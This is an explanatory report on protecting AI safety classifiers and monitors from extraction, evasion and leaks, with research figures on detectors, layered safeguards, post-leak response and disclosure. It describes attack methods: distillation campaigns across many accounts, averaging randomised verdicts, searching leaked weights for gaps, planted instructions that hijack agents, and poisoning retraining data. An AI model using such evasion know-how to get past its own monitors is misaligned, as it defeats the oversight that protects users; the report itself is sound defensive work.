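Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of use. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on Chinese companies' extraction campaigns recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for usage too high for the subscription. It also recommends that model developers, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see, because these campaigns automatically switch to another route when one provider blocks them.

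Identical text is weaker evidence that accounts belong together, because two strangers may have copied it from the same website. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that 37.4% of flagged messages to chatbots exactly repeated an earlier one, and that one widely shared jailbreak appeared 191 times. Shared internet addresses can also mislead, since a university's students may all appear to share one address.

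#### Wrongful closures

If 1% of a million honest users reach the limit, 10,000 people lose access. If the attacker's 250 accounts were closed too, nearly 98% of the 10,250 closed accounts would belong to honest users.

The number of honest users who reach a given limit depends mainly on the classifier's false-positive rate. The table assumes that a million honest users each send 1,000 messages a year, false positives occur at random, and flags don't expire.

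| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Accounts closed in a year, limit of 20 | Accounts closed in a year, limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Almost none | 3,700 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 971,000 |

A limit of 5 is workable only with a very accurate classifier. In practice, false positives are also concentrated among certain users. A toxicologist, a crime novelist or a security researcher may get as many flags in a week as most people get in years, so the closures would disproportionately affect a few professions.

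General moderation filters flag far too many messages for this purpose. In the study of messages to chatbots, one such filter flagged 3.65% of 1.5 million user messages. At that rate, the average user would reach 20 flags after about 550 messages. Many of the flags were for sexual content, which a service may want to block without treating the user as an attacker. An operator should count only flags in the categories that an attacker would want to probe. It could also let flags expire after a month. A patient attacker could then keep 250 accounts just below a limit of 5 flags and collect 5,000 flagged answers in five months, but the operator would have more time to find the accounts and update the classifier.

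#### Harm spread over many steps

Counting flags misses a harmful project if no single request looks harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring setups on about 6,200 simulated conversations with AI agents. In some, a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, an attacker planted an instruction in material the agent read.

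The scores below show how often a monitor rated a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the split requests and 0.99 on the planted instructions, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the planted instructions.

Timing was a bigger problem. Pramod and colleagues counted a detection only if the monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and its carrying out of the overall goal. In one conversation, the agent drafted a message to steal passwords at step 14 and sent the stolen data to the attacker at step 68, so a first flag at step 71 would have come too late. All the monitors did poorly by this measure when the user split up the harmful request.

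These monitors are better for choosing conversations for human review than for closing accounts. The researchers allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations. A language model also wrote most of the conversations they used, following a set pattern, and the only test against attackers who adapted to the monitors was exploratory.

### Detecting extraction

An attacker who is copying a model may send nothing that looks suspicious by itself, but the messages as a whole can still differ from normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, built a detector on this idea. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a batch of incoming messages with a batch of past ones from honest users. If $k$ measures how similar two messages are, the difference between the batches is

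$$\text{average } k(\text{past},\text{past}) + \text{average } k(\text{new},\text{new}) - 2 \times \text{average } k(\text{past},\text{new})$$

When both batches contain the same mix of messages, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the new messages are more repetitive, with an average similarity of 0.5 to one another, compared with 0.3 among past messages and 0.25 between the two batches, the result is 0.3. The operator sets the alarm level by comparing batches of legitimate traffic with each other, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

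Liu and colleagues tested a detector for extraction attacks on 14 pairings of extraction messages with normal ones, in batches of 1,500 messages. It raised a false alarm on 0.3% of batches containing only normal messages and caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the messages came from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of batches when the attacker's share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5%.

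An attacker who hides 5,000 messages at that 5% level has to send 100,000 in total, or about 67 batches. If the batches were independent, at least one would almost certainly raise an alarm. But an honest customer with the same traffic would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, so the operator should wait for repeated alarms before responding.

The batches also have to be large. In a test on five of the pairings, detection at the 5% level fell from 74.4% with 1,500 messages to 1.2% with 100. An attacker who spreads the work over hundreds of accounts may never send enough from one account to fill a useful batch. If the operator instead pools all traffic on a service with a million messages a day, 5,000 extraction messages make up 0.5% of a day's traffic, far below anything in the test. Detection therefore works best on groups of accounts that the operator already suspects are linked.

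Older detectors did much worse on text. PRADA, built to detect attacks on image classifiers, flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers when Liu and colleagues ran it in its original form.

#### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from attackers who did not account for the detector. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the attacker copied a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, using messages chosen to resemble normal traffic. Detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on the attacker's method. The copies' accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%, where guessing would score about 50%. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one task and two methods, and the researchers expect stronger attackers to do better. A less accurate copy may still be useful for evasion, which needs only a few real gaps.

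The detector depends on clean examples of honest traffic. When 1% of the supposedly honest messages came from an attacker, detection at the 5% level fell by about half. When 5% of them came from an attacker, the detector raised alarms on 62.7% of honest batches. An attacker who starts slowly, before the operator has collected the examples, could therefore damage the detector without knowing how it works.

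Evidence from live systems involves attackers who respond to defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new measures cut the data rivals harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to Anthropic, these measures include a classifier that spots attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and has turned away a meaningful amount of revenue.

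Those percentages can count only the attackers that Anthropic recognises, so they miss anyone who adapted well enough to escape notice. The measures also protect a chat model's reasoning, whereas copying a safety classifier takes far less data. Even a 99% reduction would leave 130,000 of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to its largest distiller in February. In the spam-filter experiments, that many verdicts would have been enough to disguise several messages.

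Anthropic now also charges for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. This discourages large attack campaigns, but a few thousand blocked messages cost little, and honest users also have to pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

### Random variation and several models

Randomly reversing some of a classifier's verdicts makes any one answer unreliable, but an attacker can get around this by submitting the same text several times. If the operator reverses 10% of verdicts at random, an attacker who submits each text five times and takes the majority verdict will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The operator will also wrongly block a tenth of all harmless messages.

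A milder version adds a small random amount to each score before comparing it with the threshold, so that only borderline verdicts change. This can reveal more than a consistent verdict would, because an attacker can estimate the hidden score by submitting the same text repeatedly. If the typical random amount is 0.05, the classifier blocks a text that scores exactly at the threshold half the time, and one that scores 0.05 above it 84% of the time. An attacker who knows the size of the variation can submit a borderline text 100 times, count the blocks, and estimate its score to within about 0.006.

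Randomness also lets attackers try again with a request that was blocked. A harmful request with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, but only a 23% chance in five. Randomness is therefore safest when combined with a strict limit on flagged requests.

If the operator calculates the random amount from the text and a secret key, the same text always gets the same verdict, so an attacker learns nothing more by resubmitting it. The attacker can still average the verdicts on slightly reworded versions, but each rewording may also change the real score, which makes the average less precise.

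The advisory from the three US agencies suggests another kind of variation, subtly altering responses to suspected attackers so that the data they collect is less useful. This may suit a chat model but not a safety classifier. A false "allowed" lets harmful content through, and a false "blocked" stops legitimate content from anyone the operator wrongly suspects. The agencies also warn that attackers check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

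#### Combining different classifiers

Using several differently trained models offers more lasting protection than randomness, because an attacker can't average away their differences. If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful messages and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of harmful messages get past both. If they share half their errors, 5% get past both. NCSC's 2022 guidance suggests using different designs and training them on different parts of the data. Proofpoint's second engine, which scored the same message differently for each recipient, served a similar purpose.

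Combining two classifiers takes more computing and produces more false positives than using one. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, together they may block nearly 2%. An attacker can still use the combined system's verdicts to search for a message that passes both, though such messages should be rarer.

Operators need to check that the classifiers differ in useful ways. Disagreement is valuable only when one classifier catches real harm that the other misses. In the study of messages to chatbots, a word list and a moderation filter for harassment agreed on only 7% of the messages that at least one of them flagged, partly because the word list caught jailbreaks and demands that contained nothing toxic. Some of the disagreement also came from errors. When the researchers checked the word list's category for hate, only 1.3% of its flags were correct.

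### Where the model runs and who can open it

None of these limits work on a model that an attacker can run privately. Keeping the model on the operator's servers lets the operator enforce the limits and update every copy at once. NCSC's 2022 guidance warns that an attack developed on one copy can work on every product that uses the same model, and that this matters most for consumer products.

The main drawback of running the model on a server is the loss of privacy, because users have to send their content to the operator. A classifier on the phone can check photos without uploading them, work offline and respond faster. For end-to-end encrypted messages, which the operator can't read, a classifier on the device may be the only option. An operator can combine the two approaches by running a simple model on the device and a different, stricter one on its servers for content that users upload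 anyway. Attackers who obtain the device model then learn less about the final decision, as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

Inside the organisation, the UK code calls for controls on access to models, separate environments for development, and only the access each person's work requires. For a safety model, a support worker may need to see the message and the verdict, and an engineer may need the score, but very few people need the weights. Storing thresholds separately from weights helps only a little, because someone with the weights can find a threshold from a few live verdicts. Access logs help identify the source of a leak, but they don't prevent one.

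Strict access controls make mistakes slower to fix. If a classifier starts blocking thousands of ordinary messages at night, someone on duty must be able to change the threshold or restore the previous version, neither of which requires permission to download the model. Access controls don't affect an attacker who builds a copy from outside.

### Reasons and appeals

Most of these protections work better when the operator explains less, but people who have been wrongly blocked need an explanation to decide whether to reword a message, complain or look for another service. Someone who loses an account may also lose work stored in it.

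The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, requires services that store users' content to give reasons when they restrict that content or suspend an account for breaking the law or the service's rules. They must state the facts behind the decision, the rule it rests on, whether they used automated tools, and how to challenge it. Online platforms, except small ones, must also accept complaints for at least six months and can't use software alone to decide them. It is less clear how far these duties cover a private conversation with an AI assistant, since legislators wrote the law mainly for social networks, marketplaces and similar services.

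The required reasons don't include a score or a threshold, so an operator can explain a good deal without revealing either.

| What the user wants to know | What the operator can explain | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Which message caused the problem | The whole message and its date | The words that raised the score |
| Which rule it broke | The published rule, in plain language | Entries on a confidential list |
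| How reliable the decision is | That software made it, and how often reviewers overturn such decisions | The score and threshold |
| Why the account closed | The messages that counted and the period they cover | The signals that linked it to other accounts |
| What to do next | How to appeal and how long it takes | Which edit would have let the message through |

Honest users will find the last row the hardest to accept, because the most useful advice would be what to change. The operator can usually give that advice for everyday subjects such as insults, since an attacker gains little from it. For weapons, the same advice would be instructions for evasion. In a long document, the operator can reasonably name the page that caused a block, but marking the exact phrase shows an attacker where to make changes.

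Users can't appeal a classifier's decision if a disguised refusal hides the classifier's involvement. A neutral notice can solve most of this problem by offering a review regardless of which component refused the request. Attackers can request reviews too, but they get a human reviewer's judgment of the message days later, which reveals much less about the classifier than an instant verdict does.

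The number of appeals also limits how strict the operator can be. If all 10,000 wrongly closed users appeal and each case takes ten minutes, reviewing them takes about 1,700 hours, or one person working for a year. With a limit of 5 flags and a 1% false-positive rate, it would take about 95 people working for a year. Slowing an account down and having a person review it before closing it would avoid many of those appeals.

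One successful appeal isn't enough for a user whose job keeps triggering the classifier. The operator can verify such users and raise their limits, but this makes their accounts more valuable to attackers. Anthropic found that people set up fraudulent accounts most often through its routes for education, security research and startups, and it has since tightened its checks on all three.

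## What to do after a leak

After a safety model leaks, its developer can tighten other protections within hours, but training and testing a replacement may take weeks. The developer therefore starts by containing the damage. It establishes what leaked, assumes that the leaked model no longer works, strengthens the other protections and searches past logs for signs that attackers have used the leak. It then replaces the model, tests the replacement and tells those affected. Anyone else who runs the same model needs an earlier warning, on the first day.

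### Identify the artifact and its version

If the leaked file is an exact copy, its cryptographic hash will match one in the inventory. If someone has converted or compressed the file, the hash won't match, but the developer can run a few hundred test inputs through it and see which version's scores it reproduces. The developer also needs to know whether that version is still deployed and when the leak could have begun, which determines how far back to search the logs.

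All of this is slow without preparation. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes an incident-response framework for AI, and its *Defending AI Systems* places the inventory of AI assets in the stage before an incident.

### Assume the leaked layer has failed

Suppose a product screens requests with two classifiers. The first misses 5% of harmful requests and the second misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

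$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

or 0.5%. If the first classifier leaks and attackers learn to get past it every time, only the second remains, and 10% gets through, twenty times as much.

The starting figure of 0.5% is probably too low, because classifiers tend to miss the same things. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that judge the same inputs and miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them:

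$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is zero if they are independent.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safety layers miss the same harmful actions, using 560 actions that an AI agent might propose. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one of the judges with a set of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent layers.

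The table applies the formula to the classifiers that miss 5% and 10%.

| Correlation | Gets past both before the leak | After the leak, with typical harmful requests | After the leak, with requests the first classifier already missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 10% | 36% |
| 0.43 | 3.3% | 10% | 66% |

The last column matters because an attacker with the weights can search for the first classifier's existing gaps instead of creating new ones. When the two classifiers' errors are correlated, the second often has the same gaps.

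Yang's attackers did not adapt to the defences, but real ones would. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attacks that did adapt. In every comparison precise enough to tell, a larger share of attacks got past all seven than multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates predicted. A safeguard's miss rate also depended on the type of attack. One classifier cut the success rate of one type from 74% to 3%, but let 19% of another type through. The 10% in the example therefore depends on a guess about attackers as much as on the classifier.

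### Strengthen the other layers

The operator can lower the other classifiers' thresholds, tighten rate limits, send more conversations to human reviewers or suspend the riskiest features. If a lower threshold halves the second classifier's misses, 5% gets through instead of 10%, which is still ten times the original estimate. An extra layer could help more, but only if it catches what the others miss. In Yang's test, additional rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. The operator should therefore test the whole stack before and after each change.

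These measures also block more harmless content, and adding up each safeguard's false positives can understate the total. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from tests of each one alone that all seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the combination refused 83%. Emergency settings need an end date, or they may stay in place long after the replacement is running.

### Search past logs

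An attacker who tests requests on a private copy may send only those that pass, so the logs may not contain a series of blocked attempts. Checking what the leaked classifier allowed is more useful. The operator can rerun stored traffic through a different classifier and have people review the cases where the two disagree. A cluster of harmful requests scoring just below the old threshold would also be suspicious, though a careful attacker would leave a wider margin.

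Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first, so one confirmed case justifies a search for similar ones. Finding nothing is weak evidence that nobody used the leak. The operator may have deleted the relevant logs, and an attacker can use a leaked model for reversal or disclosure without contacting the live product.

### Why a new threshold or more training may not be enough

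Lowering the threshold is quick, but it only stops requests that score just below the old one. An attacker with the weights can reword a request until it scores 0.1, which would still get through if the threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.3.

Retraining on the same data can fail for a similar reason. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, then trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They altered test images until one network misclassified all of them, and then tested the other two on the altered images.

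| Change to the images | Misread by a network with the same training images | Misread by a network with different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Just enough to fool the original network | 6–26% | 5–8% |
| Larger | 96–98% | 22–50% |
| Random noise of the larger size | About 3% | About 3% |

With the larger changes, a new network trained on the same images gave almost no protection. Training on new images helped considerably but didn't solve the problem. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) suggests that networks learn similar weights even from different samples because they learn the same general patterns, although this explanation didn't account for all the shared mistakes.

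These were small digit-recognition networks, so the percentages don't apply to text classifiers. The closest evidence on text comes from chat models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models and measured how similarly the models represent ordinary text. Whenever two models were highly similar, a jailbreak's strength against one predicted well whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so a low similarity score doesn't prove that jailbreaks won't transfer.

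### What makes a replacement different

A developer can change the training data, the underlying model or the information that the classifier receives. The digit experiment supports changing the data, but that alone may leave a weakness in the underlying model. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxic text, each on two different datasets. Within each model, attacks depended most on the same internal component with both datasets. Switching that component off restored 23 to 70 percentage points of accuracy on the attacked texts. Doing so might serve as a stopgap after a leak, though attackers could look for another weak point.

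Changing the underlying model addresses weaknesses that a classifier inherits from it. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that attackers with a pretrained model's weights can often predict which jailbreaks will work on models fine-tuned from it. Buying a better classifier from the same supplier may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a developer or an architecture, or if both are accurate.

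Attacks designed for one classifier can be much less effective against a classifier with a different architecture. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), attackers with full access to an image-reading safety classifier designed images to set off false alarms. Of these images, 76–86% worked on that classifier, but at most 3.7% worked on classifiers with different image-processing components.

Giving a classifier different information can help even without retraining. Anthropic's older system used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the answer, so neither saw the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues let a request classifier read the answer as well. Testers of that setup found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, or 0.009 per thousand, about half the older system's rate. The difference could be luck, since a result at least this favourable would occur about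 a quarter of the time if the two systems were equally vulnerable. The researchers also found that the errors of a probe reading the chat model's internal activations and those of a separate classifier were less alike than the errors of two separate classifiers. Attackers would also need the chat model's weights to practise against a probe.

A developer can avoid much of the delay by training an unlike classifier in advance and storing it separately from the one in use.

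### Test the replacement

The most direct way to test a replacement model is to try inputs that defeat the leaked one. Some should be inputs that pass the leaked model by a wide margin, because those are the most likely to defeat the replacement too. If none of 59 randomly chosen inputs works on the replacement, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such inputs do.

That test covers only attacks that already exist, so the developer should also run an uplift test on the new system, comparing testers who have the leaked file with testers who don't. The developer also has to check that the replacement doesn't block much more harmless content, since rushed retraining can make a classifier stricter without making it more accurate.

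### Updating from a few examples

A developer may be able to repair the old classifier while it builds a new one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a repair that starts from a single successful example of each kind of attack. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the developer retrains the classifier on them together with harmless chats. In tests with six kinds of jailbreak on three chat models, this cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold, and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. After retraining on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with all the imitations.

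Peng and colleagues caution that rapid updating works only if the developer notices attacks early and the first few successes do little harm. A leak makes attacks harder to notice early, because attackers can prepare in private. But the developer has the same file, so its testers can look for gaps and supply examples for the update before attackers exploit them. For a classifier that guards against mass-casualty weapons, even one successful attack may be too many, so rapid updating can't replace the other layers of defense.

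Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that recognises unfamiliar prompts and retrains on them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, though one attack took 38. It still scored about 85% on familiar prompts, using a measure that counts both missed harm and false alarms. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier continuously against an attacking model that keeps changing its methods. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content on nine benchmarks. That is a good result for general use, but the benchmark prompts weren't written by someone who had studied the classifier's previous weights.

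Attackers can target the update process itself. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers who could submit jailbreaks to a process like this, which Anthropic uses, needed to corrupt only about 1% of the training data to make the updated classifier block harmless content of their choice or miss jailbreaks. After a leak, a developer should therefore prefer examples from its own testers, inspect the imitations before training on them, and check each update against data that outsiders can't influence.

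### Artifacts that nobody can replace

Replacing a classifier or changing its threshold can remove much of an attacker's advantage in evading it, but this can't undo a leak of red-team data, and the attacks in that data may also work on other companies' models. The practical response is to treat each recorded attack as public, fix the weaknesses behind the most severe ones first, and privately warn other developers whose models may be vulnerable.

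A leaked predictor of real-world hazards, such as one that identifies toxic molecules, is just as useful to an attacker after its developer replaces it. The developer can only make the attacker's later steps harder, for example by warning the authorities and the suppliers of relevant materials. Any resources set aside for a replacement would be better spent on this.

### Tell those affected

Operators who run the leaked model need to know which version leaked, when, and what to install instead. The public notice can be less detailed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends basing disclosure on how severe a weakness is, how easily attacks transfer and scale, and whether developers can patch it. It distinguishes information that documents a weakness from information that makes the weakness much easier to exploit. By that standard, a developer can name the affected versions and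 publish overall error rates but should withhold working attacks.

A notice should also state accurately what the fix achieves. Patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Apple and Proofpoint both responded to reports about their models by pointing to other checks. Such a statement is most useful with evidence of how well those checks work.

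#### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders will also test a leaked model, and some will want to report the flaws they find. They may not know whether a company wants such reports, because AI companies' disclosure policies differ widely in whether they acknowledge AI-specific flaws (*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, 2025).

The NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute give joint advice on handling reports of ways to bypass a model's safeguards in the Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. It covers bounty programmes, which pay for these reports, and disclosure programmes, which accept them without paying. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies want developers to have mature security practices first, because otherwise they may mishandle the reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI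 Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies also recommend a clear scope, an internal review before launch, and reports that staff can easily track and reproduce. They caution that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They leave open how to judge a bypass's severity without knowing where the model is in use, and how companies should cooperate on attacks that work on several models.

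The agencies warn that sorting the reports can take significant resources. If a leak brought in 400 reports in a week, each took 20 minutes to check, and 5% were valid, staff would spend about 133 hours finding 20 real problems. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes a similar burden in the security company's own programme, where valid reports have always been a fairly small share and AI has made the problem much worse. The software project cURL stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

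After a leak, many people will examine the same file and report the same gaps. Once the replacement model is running, the developer can reduce duplicates by accepting only reports of bypasses that also work on it, and by letting outsiders check this before they submit. That check needs a strict limit on queries, because an attacker could use it to test attacks on the new model.
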